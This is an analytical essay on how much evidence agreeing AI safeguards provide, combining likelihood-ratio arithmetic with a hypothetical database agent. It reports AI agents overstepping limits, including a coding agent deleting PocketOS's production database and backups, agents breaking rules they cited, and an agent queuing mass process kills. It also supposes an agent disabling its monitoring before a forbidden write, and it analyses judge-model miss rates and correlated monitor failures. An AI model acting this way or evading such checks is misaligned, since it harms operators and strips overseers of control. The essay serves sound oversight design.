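# Evidential weight when several independent safeguards all hold on the same occasion

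## What it means for several safeguards to hold at once

Organisations that run AI systems usually put several safeguards around them. A safeguard is anything meant to prevent, forbid, detect or record a harmful action by the system, such as a technical block, a written instruction or a log file. It holds on a given occasion if it stops or flags a harmful attempt, or if it reports nothing wrong. Often every safeguard holds on the same occasion, and people find this reassuring. How reassured they should be depends on whether they want to conclude that nothing bad happened, that the safeguards work, or that the AI system is safe.

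Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a language model that runs commands and uses software tools by itself) for nightly maintenance on a customer database. The company has three safeguards.

1. The agent's credentials are read-only for customer records, so the database refuses any attempt to change or delete one. This is an *architectural gate*, a technical barrier that makes an action impossible or stops it.
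2. The company's instructions forbid the agent to change those records. This is an *operator rule*, and it works only if the agent obeys it or something enforces it. After each run a *judge model*, a second language model, reads the transcript and reports whether the agent kept the rule.
3. The database keeps an *audit log*, a record of actions that staff can check afterwards.

One morning the staff find that all three safeguards held overnight. The database refused no requests, the judge model reported no breach, and the log shows no write to a customer record.

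In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, puts the outage at 30 hours. The company eventually recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The founder, posting as lifeof_jer, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken, so by that account PocketOS had rules but they did not prevent the deletion.

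### A barrier, a norm and a witness

Safety engineers have argued for decades about what counts as a barrier. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, surveyed the competing usages and proposed defining a barrier as a means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents". Sklet also required a barrier function to have a direct and significant effect on the event, and classed anything with at most an indirect effect as a "risk influencing factor".

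The read-only credential passes that test easily. The log does not, because a deletion goes through whether or not the database logs it. Someone who reads the log in time may restore the deleted records, but it is the restoration that limits the damage. The log only prompts it by providing evidence of what happened.

The operator rule is harder to classify. According to Sklet, Erik Hollnagel, a researcher on industrial safety, distinguishes functional barriers from "incorporeal" ones. A functional barrier, such as a lock, sets a precondition that the user must meet before going further. An incorporeal barrier, typically a rule or guideline, is not present in the situation and depends on the user's knowledge.

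AI agents can break a rule even when they know it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 trials in which agents recommended a vendor that a regulation ruled out. In 96 per cent of them, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation it went on to break. *Concordat* (2026) compared a rule with a software gate in customer-service tasks where customers pressed the agent to hurry. Agents running on Haiku, a small Anthropic model, were told to get the customer's confirmation before making changes, and they broke this rule in 29 of 128 runs. When the software withheld the tools for making changes until the customer had said yes, there were no violations.

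Compliance also varies with circumstances the rule doesn't mention. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) found that agents set up to persist until a task is done break operators' constraints more often when the task cannot be finished within the rules. The violation rate fell when a user asked questions along the way, but not when the user was quiet, and no user is awake to ask questions during nightly maintenance.

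A rule against changing customer records is no evidence that the agent left them alone. Any evidence comes from the judge model's check, and its strength depends on how well such models judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge model in commercial use with the company's coding agent. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the judge to a bad decision. A fast yes-or-no filter checks each action, and a slower pass with written reasoning re-examines whatever the filter flags. Together the two stages missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

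That judge rules on an action before it runs, so it can block it. The judge in the database example reads the transcript afterwards and can only report. The company therefore has one barrier (the credential), one rule, and two records of what happened (the judge model's report and the log). Counting "three safeguards" hides these differences, which affect the arithmetic people usually apply to layered protection.

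### Defence in depth and the multiplication argument

Engineers call the practice of placing several protections one behind another *defence in depth*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the term for reactor safety, and its *Defense in depth* traces the strategy to the trench systems of the First World War. The NRC glossary describes the strategy as creating "multiple independent and redundant layers" so that nobody relies on a single one, however robust. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, AI developers have adopted the idea because every current technique for managing AI risk has flaws, and another layer may catch what one misses.

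The quantitative case for layers is a multiplication. A *miss* is a harmful action that a safeguard lets through or fails to report, and the *joint miss rate* of a set of safeguards is the share of harmful actions that all of them miss. If three safeguards each miss 1 harmful action in 10, and their misses are unrelated, the joint miss rate is

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1000}.$$

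Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 would, if their failures were independent, all fail together once in ten billion times, far less often than a single technique that fails 1 time in 100. They add that if the ten always failed on the same occasions, the joint failure rate would stay at 1 in 10 and nine of the techniques would add nothing.

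The argument requires the safeguards' failures to be unrelated. Formally, they must be conditionally independent, meaning that among harmful actions, one safeguard's missing an action doesn't change the probability that another misses it too. A common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason, violates this condition.

The multiplication also assumes that each layer is able to detect the harmful action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that answers from company documents, using invented detection rates. When a user types a malicious instruction directly, the model misses 40 per cent of attempts, an input filter 30 per cent and an output filter 50 per cent, so 6 per cent get past all three. When the instruction is inside a document that the assistant retrieves, the input filter detects almost none of the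 attempts, and 42 per cent get past all three layers. If the assistant fetches a document that the user has no right to see, none of the three layers detects it. Only access control on the documents prevents this, cutting the share that gets through from 100 per cent to 2 per cent.

The PocketOS incident shows the same gap. The agent deleted the database through a single call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. A read-only database credential would not block that call, and a log stored inside the database would have been deleted too.

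A miss can be defined in more than one way. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested pattern-matching rules and judge models on 560 agent actions that ought to be blocked. One judge answered "review" on 47 of them, which passes the decision to a human. Whether that counts as a catch depends on whether a human is there, and switching between counting it as a catch and as a miss reversed five of the study's conclusions. If an agent acts at three in the morning and nobody opens the escalation until nine, the escalation reports the action but does not prevent it.

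The company's credential is a barrier that can stop a deletion, while its judge model and log are witnesses that can only reveal one. Suppose each misses 1 attempt in 10, independently. Then 1 attempt in 10 gets past the credential and deletes customer records. The chance that an attempt succeeds and neither the judge nor the log reveals it is 1 in 1,000. That figure is useful for estimating undiscovered damage, but it doesn't mean that the records are safe 999 times in 1,000.

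### Clean events and blocked events

The quiet morning described earlier is a *clean event*, meaning that no safeguard reports anything wrong. Suppose that on another night the agent mistakes some old customer records for duplicates and issues a command to delete them. The database refuses the command, the judge model flags the attempt, and the log records the refused command. This is a *blocked event*. All three safeguards hold here too, but they provide a quite different kind of evidence.

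The difference is whether anything tested the safeguards. A *demand* is an occasion when a safeguard has to act. Sklet lists the ability to function on demand among the main measures of a barrier's performance. On a clean night the read-only credential faces no demand, so the morning's reports would look the same even if somebody had misconfigured it months ago.

A safeguard can have a long record without violations even if it has rarely been tested. In the first run of *Concordat*'s pressure test with Haiku, the model tried only once to make a change before the customer had said yes, and the software blocked it. The system prevented violations mostly by making the tools unavailable to the model. This is a good method, but it meant that the run tested the blocking step only once.

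A blocked event supplies the missing test of a safeguard, but it is also bad news about the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have torn down AI training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The judge model stopped the commands before they ran. Anthropic presents this as a success of the safeguard, and it is one, but the agent still attempted something very destructive.

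It is less clear what the attempt reveals about the agent, because a refused deletion is consistent with any of the four sources of dangerous actions that Anthropic distinguishes: overeagerness, an honest mistake about what a command will affect, hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads, and a model pursuing a goal of its own.

Some blocks are also false alarms. Anthropic's judge wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. At that rate, and with its 17 per cent miss rate, most of its blocks would fall on harmless actions if fewer than about 1 action in 200 were harmful. The database example avoids this problem because the rule forbids every change to a customer record, so a refused deletion is a breach on any reading.

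### Three claims that agreement might support

We can compare the evidence for different conclusions using a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the observation has no bearing on it. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the observation by the ratio gives the odds afterwards.

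Suppose the agent attempts to change a customer record on 1 night in 100, the credential, the judge model and the log each independently miss 1 attempt in 10, and there are no false alarms. The attempt rate is invented, but the miss rate is realistic, at least for a judge model. In Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers, the judge missed 11 per cent of planted dangerous commands.

Two of the claims need a specific alternative. For the claim that the safeguards are reliable, the alternative is that each misses half of all attempts. For the claim that the agent is safe, we compare an agent that makes an attempt on 1 night in 10,000 with one that does so on 1 night in 100.

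| Observation | No customer record changed | The safeguards are reliable | The agent is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean event | about 99 | 0.999 | 1.01 |
| Blocked event, all three respond | certain for this attempt, since the database refused it | 5.8 | 0.01 |

The clean event is strong evidence that no record changed. Such a change happens on 1 night in 1,000, and when it does, the judge and the log both fail to report it only 1 time in 100. On harmless nights, both reports are clean about 99 times in 100. The clean reports therefore raise the odds against damage from 999:1 to roughly 99,000:1. The credential had already cut the chance of damage from 1 night in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

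The same clean event is no evidence that the safeguards are reliable. Nearly every clean night is clean because the agent attempted nothing, and on those nights good and bad safeguards produce identical reports. The likelihood ratio is even slightly below 1, because bad safeguards add a few clean reports by missing real attempts. The event is also almost no evidence that the agent is safe, since an agent that misbehaves on 1 night in 100 does nothing wrong on the other 99.

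The pattern reverses for the blocked event, which is nearly six times as probable with the reliable safeguards as with the poor ones, and a hundred times as probable with the unsafe agent as with the safe one.

These ratios depend on the assumptions, especially how often an unsafe agent would misbehave. If an unsafe agent would attempt a deletion every other night, a single clean night would be twice as probable with a safe agent, which is modest evidence of safety. One clean night provides little evidence about rare misbehaviour, which is the kind that worries operators of otherwise well-behaved agents.

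The credential, the rule and the log of writes all concern changes to customer records, so they don't rule out other kinds of harm. An agent with read-only access can still copy every record and send it elsewhere while all three safeguards hold.

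## How much agreement counts when the safeguards are independent

On a quiet morning the company's staff have several reports about the same night, and they need a rule for combining them. Bayes' rule provides one. Write $H$ for the claim that no customer record changed overnight, $\neg H$ for the claim that at least one did, and $E$ for a report. The probability that $H$ and $E$ are both true is $P(E\mid H)\,P(H)$, and it is also $P(H\mid E)\,P(E)$. Setting these equal, doing the same for $\neg H$, and dividing one equation by the other gives the odds form of the rule:

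$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, and the second is the odds before the report. For two reports, the likelihood ratio splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid \neg H,E_1)}.$$

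If the reports are conditionally independent, then once we fix whether a record changed, $E_1$ does not affect the probability of $E_2$. We can therefore drop $E_1$ from the last factor, which leaves the ratio for $E_2$ alone. The combined ratio is the product of the two individual ratios, and the same step works for any number of reports.

D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, an introduction to probabilistic reasoning for use in courts, illustrates this with boxes of balls. Some boxes contain only white balls, and others contain one white ball and twelve black ones. A white draw is 13 times as probable from an all-white box as from a mixed one. If you put the ball back, shake the box and draw white again, the combined ratio is 13 × 13 = 169. The draws are conditionally independent because you put the ball back. If you kept it out, a second white draw from a mixed box would be impossible,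 so two white draws would prove that the box was all white. Dependence can therefore make agreement stronger or weaker evidence, although with safeguards the usual worry is that it makes agreement weaker evidence.

### Three clear reports

The judge model and the log check each report on the night, but the credential does not, because nothing tests it on a clean night. Suppose, then, that a script checks the permissions in force overnight and reports "clear" if the agent could not have written to customer records.

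Suppose also that each of the three reports "clear" with probability 0.99 if no record changed and with probability 0.10 if one did. Each clear report has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.10 = 9.9. If the reports are conditionally independent, three of them together have a ratio of

$$9.9^3\approx 970.$$

If 1 such night in 100 has a changed record, the odds against a change are 99 to 1 before the staff read anything. If the safeguards all hold, the odds rise to 99 × 970, or about 96,000 to 1. With one run a night, that would be one hidden change in about 260 years of clear mornings.

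The ratio of 970 is large almost entirely because its denominator is small. The probability of three clear reports on a harmless night is 0.97, which could rise to at most 1. The probability of three clear reports after a change is 0.001, the joint miss rate of the three checks. If their misses always coincided, that probability would be 0.10 and the ratio would be only about 10. Independence therefore matters mostly on nights with a change, and a long run of harmless nights provides almost no data on how the safeguards behave then.

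### Independence given the truth

If two safeguards' reports both carry information about the records, the reports are related overall. With the figures above, the judge model raises an alarm on about 1.9 per cent of nights. If the log check has already raised one, the chance that the judge model does too is about 43 per cent, because the first alarm is strong evidence that a record was changed.

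The two checks' results are correlated because both depend on whether a record was changed. Among nights with a changed record, the judge misses 1 change in 10 whether or not the log check misses it. Among harmless nights, the judge raises a false alarm 1 time in 100 whatever the log check reports. To test for independence, a company therefore has to separate the harmful nights from the harmless ones and look for a correlation within each group, rather than just check whether its safeguards usually agree.

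### Two readers of one log

In the example, the judge model reads the agent's transcript. Suppose the company saves money by having the judge read only the audit log, which the staff also search in their check. If a change is missing from the log, the judge and the staff will almost certainly both report "clear", however careful they are.

How much this matters depends on where the errors come from. In the table below, each reader's false-clear rate (the probability of reporting "clear" after a change) stays at 1 in 10, but the share due to gaps in the log varies. The readers' own mistakes are independent, and so is the permissions check.

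| Changes missing from the log | Likelihood ratio of the two readers' clear reports | Odds against a change after all three reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 96,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 54 | 53,000 to 1 |
| 5 in 100 | 19 | 18,000 to 1 |
| 10 in 100 | 9.8 | 9,600 to 1 |

In the bottom row, the readers make almost no mistakes of their own, so their two reports count as one observation. Each reader's accuracy is the same in every row, so testing the judge and the staff separately wouldn't reveal which row the company is in. Adding readers doesn't help much, because if the log omits 5 changes in 100, their combined ratio can't exceed 20 however many there are.

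Roche and Shogenji prove in *Dwindling Confirmation* that if a report bears on a claim only through an intermediate fact, it supports the claim less than it supports that fact. For example, when the log omits 5 changes in 100, the judge's clear report has a ratio of about 19 for "the log contains no write" but only 9.9 for "no record changed".

So far the gaps in the log have a known rate. A shared failure that nobody has allowed for can be worse, because further agreement can then be a reason for less confidence, as Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues showed in *Too good to be true* (2016).

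### What counts as independent evidence

Philosophers of science have argued about these questions by debating the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, the claim that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. Whether the thesis is true depends on what "varied" means, though most people find it obvious.

One answer, developed by Fitelson in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001), is based on how much support each piece of evidence gives. As Schupbach restates it in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), two pieces of evidence are independent regarding a hypothesis if each supports it to the same degree whether or not we already have the other. Conditional independence guarantees this if we measure support by the likelihood ratio, since each clear report multiplies the odds that no record changed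 by 9.9, however many came before. The guarantee fails if we measure support by the rise in probability, since the first clear report adds 0.9 percentage points and the second only 0.09. Fitelson argued that natural constraints on independent evidence rule out all but a very small class of measures of support.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, looked at the sources instead. In their model a source is either perfectly reliable, with probability $r$, or a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability $a$ whatever the facts are. Two sources are independent if learning that one is a randomiser tells us nothing about the other. Bovens and Hartmann compared two positive reports from independent sources with two from a single source. The independent sources give more support only if

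$$(1-a)(1-r)<\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In one of their examples, $a$ and $r$ are both 0.2 and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 per cent. Two positive reports from a single instrument raise it to 80 per cent, while two from independent instruments raise it to only 77 per cent. The single instrument raises it more because a randomiser with $a = 0.2$ seldom gives two positive reports in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works. *Confirmation* (2003), a chapter of a later book, concludes that the variety-of-evidence thesis is false under certain plausible interpretations.

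This exception rarely applies to clean events. The positive report there is "clear", and a broken monitor usually reports "clear" every night, so $a$ is close to 1 and the inequality holds whatever $r$ is. The exception is more likely to apply to blocked events, because a broken monitor may rarely raise an alarm, which makes $a$ small. If $a$ is 0.1 and the staff think their judge model has less than about a 44 per cent chance of being reliable, a second alarm from the same judge is stronger evidence in this model than an alarm from another judge of equal quality.

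That last result is hard to believe, and *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) traces the problem to the assumption that unreliable sources behave like randomisers, which they seldom do. If you compute a misleading correlation twice from the same data, you get the same number twice. Claveau's other example is the OPERA experiment, which appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a systematic error, which an identical rerun would have reproduced. A second group, ICARUS, used different detectors, so its measurement could avoid OPERA's detector fault, although both groups depended on the same neutrino beam from CERN.

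Claveau therefore replaced the randomiser with a stuck source, which always gives a positive report or always gives a negative one. In Claveau's simplified version of the model, with $a$ and $r$ again at 0.2 and a hypothesis that starts at 50 per cent, one positive report raises the hypothesis to 69 per cent. A second positive report from an independent source raises it to 84 per cent. If the second positive report comes from the same source, it raises the hypothesis to 88 per cent if unreliable sources randomise, but leaves it at 69 per cent if they are stuck.

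Judge models probably make both random errors, which vary from run to run, and systematic ones, which tend to repeat. Running a judge again would catch some of the random misses. But most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the judge mistook a user's remark for permission, and a second run on the same transcript would probably repeat many of those. A company that counts the two runs as independent reports is making the wrong assumption about the errors that matter most.

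Real safeguards are also rarely completely separate or completely shared. When Claveau allowed for degrees of independence, exceptions to the thesis returned, with more independence sometimes meaning less support when sources had less than an 18 per cent chance of being reliable. Landes (2020) traced these exceptions to inconsistencies in Claveau's measure and showed that they disappear under a simpler one, in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*. I wouldn't expect the exceptions to matter for safeguards anyway, because a company that trusted a monitor so little would be unlikely to rely on it.

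Landes doesn't regard the thesis as vindicated. In another model, developed with Barbara Osimani, even reliable sources sometimes make mistakes and unreliable ones lean towards positive reports, and the thesis fails there too in some cases. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, they conclude that the worth of consistent results depends on how one models unreliability. Their assumptions fit AI monitors better than the perfect source in the other two models does, because even a good judge model misses some harmful actions.

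### Ruling out explanations of a false "clear"

Schupbach thinks that all these definitions miss what scientists want from varied evidence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other kinds of pollen, which ruled out the unusual shape of the first kind as the cause. He also tried inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Together these experiments made a strong case, but they were far from independent in their reliability, because they were alike in most respects and shared many possible sources of error. They were not conditionally independent either, because if a vital force did cause the motion, seeing it in one kind of pollen would make it more probable in the next.

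On Schupbach's account, a new result adds variety if we would expect it under the hypothesis but expect its absence under a rival explanation that earlier results had not ruled out. If the hypothesis and the rival are mutually exclusive, the gain from eliminating the rival is greater the more plausible it was and the better it fitted the earlier evidence.

This fits the odds calculation better than Schupbach's criticism of independence might suggest. If a record has changed, there are various reasons $k$ why the checks might still report "clear". The joint miss rate is a sum over them:

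$$P(\text{all clear}\mid\neg H)=\sum_k P(k\mid\neg H)\,P(\text{all clear}\mid\neg H,k).$$

A new safeguard reduces this sum if it would probably raise an alarm in the cases that the others miss, even if it isn't independent of them in every respect. Multiplying the separate false-clear rates still requires conditional independence, so a company can use Schupbach's test to choose safeguards but not to assign a number to their agreement.

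For the database, the test starts with the staff's log check. The staff could wrongly report "clear" if they overlooked an entry, if the log omitted the write, or if the change went through a route that the log doesn't cover. The table shows what some further checks would add. The backup comparison is one that the company could introduce.

| Added check | Explanation of a false "clear" that it addresses | Explanation that remains |
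|---|---|---|
| Judge model reading only the log | The staff overlooked an entry | The log omitted the write |
| Judge model reading the transcript | The log omitted a write that the agent issued openly | The agent ran a script whose contents the transcript doesn't show |
| Permissions check | The script wrote to the records with the agent's own credential | The agent used another credential or the infrastructure provider's controls |
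| Comparison with the previous evening's backup | The change went through any of these routes | Something changed the backup as well |

A judge model that reads only the log duplicates the staff's work, but if it reads the transcript, it addresses a different failure. The permissions check also adds evidence, but it would have returned "clear" in a case like PocketOS, where the deletion went through the infrastructure provider. The backup comparison covers that route only if the agent can't reach the backup, and at PocketOS the agent could reach it.

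"Rule out" is too strong for most of these checks. Schupbach's formal condition requires the new result to be almost impossible if the rival explanation is true. When a check has a miss rate like the 17 per cent of Anthropic's judge, a clear report from it makes an openly issued write less likely but does not eliminate the possibility.

### When the inputs are wrong

Even with perfect conditional independence, the calculation depends on the false-clear rate and the base rate (how often a record changes). The table shows how the 96,000 to 1 figure changes when one of these rates is wrong by a factor of ten.

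| Assumption | Odds against a change after three clear reports |
|---|---|
| False-clear rate 0.10 for each check, changes on 1 night in 100 | 96,000 to 1 |
| False-clear rate 0.01 for each check | 96 million to 1 |
| False-clear rate 1.0 for one check | 9,600 to 1 |
| False-clear rate 1.0 for every check | 96 to 1 |
| Changes on 1 night in 1,000 | 970,000 to 1 |
| Changes on 1 night in 10 | 8,700 to 1 |

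The calculation uses the base rate once but a false-clear rate for each safeguard, so a tenfold error in all three false-clear rates changes the answer by a factor of about a thousand. A check with a false-clear rate of 1.0 reports "clear" after every change, as a log check would if somebody had switched off logging. Three such checks leave the odds almost unchanged.

The company can estimate each check's false-clear rate by planting changes in a copy of the database and counting how many the check misses. If it records which checks miss each change, the test also provides evidence on whether the checks tend to miss the same changes.

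The base rate is harder to estimate, but the calculation needs it. In D'Agostini's example, if mixed boxes are 13 times as common as all-white ones, a white draw only makes the two types equally likely. A company that estimates the base rate by counting the changes its safeguards have caught will miss some, though the error is small. Even if the three checks always failed together, 9 changes in 10 would still be counted, so the estimate would be only a tenth too low. But failing together would cut the likelihood ratio from 970 to about 10.

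## When complete agreement should lower confidence

The likelihood ratio of 970 for the three clear reports depends on the checks' misses being unrelated, which they would not be if something had disabled all the checks together. For instance, a configuration mistake might have pointed the permissions script, the log search and the judge model at a test copy of the system where nothing happens. In this *hidden state*, every check reports "clear" whatever the agent did to the real records, and the staff can't tell from the reports that anything is wrong.

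Let $c$ be the chance of the hidden state on any night, here 1 per cent. All $n$ checks report "clear" either because they are in the hidden state or because they are working and none raises an alarm. With the same error rates as before, the likelihood ratio for "no record changed" is

$$\frac{c+(1-c)\,0.99^n}{c+(1-c)\,0.10^n}.$$

| Checks that all report "clear" | Ratio if misses are unrelated | Ratio with a 1 per cent hidden state |
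|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 98 | 49 |
| 3 | 970 | 88 |
| 4 | 9,600 | 95.2 |
| 5 | 95,000 | 95.1 |

With three checks, the odds against a changed record drop from 96,000 to 1 to about 8,700 to 1.

The ratio can't exceed $1/c$, which is 100 here, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least $c$. With three checks, the checks' own misses contribute only 0.001 to the denominator, while the hidden state contributes 0.01. Adding more checks would shrink only the smaller contribution. If the company instead made the hidden state ten times rarer, the ratio for three checks would rise to about 485.

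The ratio drops slightly from four checks to five because of false alarms. Each working check raises one on 1 harmless night in 100, so the more checks there are, the less likely it is that they all stay silent. In the hidden state they always stay silent. Silence from a very large number of checks therefore points to the hidden state, which is equally likely whether or not a record changed. The ratio is 82 for twenty checks and 37 for a hundred, and it falls toward 1 as more are added. When false alarms are more common, it starts to fall with fewer checks. If each check raised a false alarm on 1 harmless night in 10, the ratio would peak at 67 with three checks and fall to 36 with ten.

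For a company with three or four safeguards on one night, the ceiling on confidence matters far more than the fall, but the fall becomes important over many nights if the hidden state persists. Three working checks should produce at least one alarm, false or real, on about 4 per cent of nights. After about 115 consecutive mornings without an alarm, the probability of the hidden state rises from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. A single false alarm would rule out the hidden state, so occasional false alarms are reassuring.

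### Pots, witnesses and prime numbers

Gunn and colleagues worked out the general version of this model, which has two hypotheses and a hidden variable that determines how the measurements behave under each. They apply Bayes' rule by summing over the possible values of the hidden variable, as the formula above does for working and disabled checks.

In the simplest example, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot found in Britain was made there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element comes back positive 70 per cent of the time for British clay and 30 per cent for Italian. But 1 per cent of pots were contaminated with the element during production, and these test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made. Starting from even odds, five positive results out of five raise the probability of British origin to about 95 per cent. Further positive results lower it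 towards 50 per cent, because a pot that keeps testing positive is probably contaminated.

In a police line-up, too, agreement among more witnesses can be weaker evidence of guilt. Gunn and colleagues assumed, using figures from an experiment with eyewitnesses, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. In a biased line-up, perhaps one where the suspect looks unlike everyone else, 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If half of all suspects are guilty and 1 per cent of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 per cent with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 52 per cent with thirteen. If only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten in agreement are still weaker evidence than three.

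Confidence falls much faster here than in the database example because unanimity is unlikely even when the suspect is guilty. Five witnesses would all identify a guilty suspect in a fair line-up only 4 per cent of the time, whereas five working checks all report "clear" on 95 per cent of harmless nights.

Under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty. In the model, a unanimous guilty verdict is weaker evidence of guilt than a divided one, assuming error rates estimated for modern juries and a small chance that the trial was biased. The judges talked to each other, though, so the exact numbers mean little.

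In one cryptographic example, repeated agreement raises confidence up to a limit but doesn't lower it. The Rabin–Miller test checks whether a number is prime, and each round wrongly accepts a composite number at most 1 time in 4. After 64 rounds, the chance of a wrong acceptance should be at most $2^{-128}$. But a memory error could alter the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about $2.6\times10^{-13}$ for code that has been in ordinary memory for a month, more than $2^{80}$ times larger than $2^{-128}$. Extra rounds can't reduce that chance. They don't lower confidence either, because a working test never rejects a prime, so a long run of passes is what one would expect from a prime.

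### What the ceiling and the fall depend on

The model assumes that the hidden state affects every source and makes their reports uninformative. If contaminated pots still tested positive slightly more often when they were British, confidence would fall as contamination became likely, then rise towards certainty as the weak evidence accumulated. Similarly, if each disabled check in the database example still caught 1 change in 5, three clear reports would have a ratio of about 160, and further checks would still help.

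Another check adds much more evidence if the hidden state can't affect it. A fourth check that the hidden state can affect raises the ratio from 88 to 95, while an equally accurate one that it can't affect raises the ratio to about 870. The unaffected check could be a comparison with the previous evening's backup, run from a separate system that doesn't share the other checks' configuration.

The calculation also assumed that the hidden state was equally likely every night, whether or not a record had changed. In the pot example, if 80 per cent of contaminated pots were British, a long run of positive results would leave the probability of British origin at 80 per cent instead of 50. For safeguards, the hidden state is probably more likely on nights when a record has changed. A botched deployment could both corrupt customer records and disable the checks, and an agent could switch off its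 monitoring before a forbidden write. If the hidden state has a 10 per cent chance on nights with a change and a 1 per cent chance on other nights, three clear reports have a ratio of only 9.6. With enough checks, complete agreement would become evidence that a record had changed.

The ceiling is therefore set by how often the checks fail together when something has gone wrong.

### Shared errors in panels of AI models

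Several studies have measured how often AI models get the same questions wrong. Answering questions differs from judging an agent's actions, but the right answers are known, so the researchers could count shared errors directly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither, and the majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct. Kohli summarised the overlap in their errors as an *effective number of votes*. If every pair of judges has error correlation $\varphi$ and each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average error of $n$ judges has variance $\sigma^2[1+(n-1)\varphi]/n$. The number of independent judges whose average would vary equally is

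$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\varphi}.$$

The average correlation $\varphi$ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above $1/\varphi$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9 per cent of them. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when they all agreed. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the effective number of independent judges was only 2.7.

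The effective number does not work as an exponent for calculating a joint miss rate. The judges were individually wrong on 32 per cent of items. Raising 0.32 to the power 2.2 gives an estimate of about 8 per cent for all nine being wrong together, but the actual figure was 5 per cent. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than 1 item in 1,000.

The effective number also depends on what one measures. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges gave only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on the same kind of task. When they compared the panel with groups of human annotators, it was worth 2.3 to 6.5 people, depending on the task and the measure. Replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with individually weaker ones made small panels more diverse and slightly more accurate.

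A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed each of them. Kohli's panel scored within a fraction of a point of its best member, and did worse than that member on two other datasets. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

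Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. For two models judging false claims, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both accept a claim as

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' error rates on false claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 open-weight models, reading verdicts both from the models' outputs and from simple classifiers trained on their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, shared errors were slightly more common across families than within them.

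The formula applies directly to the database. Two checks that each miss 1 change in 10 have a joint miss rate of 1 per cent if their misses are unrelated, 3.3 per cent if the correlation is 0.26 and 4.2 per cent if it is 0.36. The ratio for two clear reports is then 98, 29 or 23 respectively. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 helps, but the ratio remains far below the 98 that independence would give.

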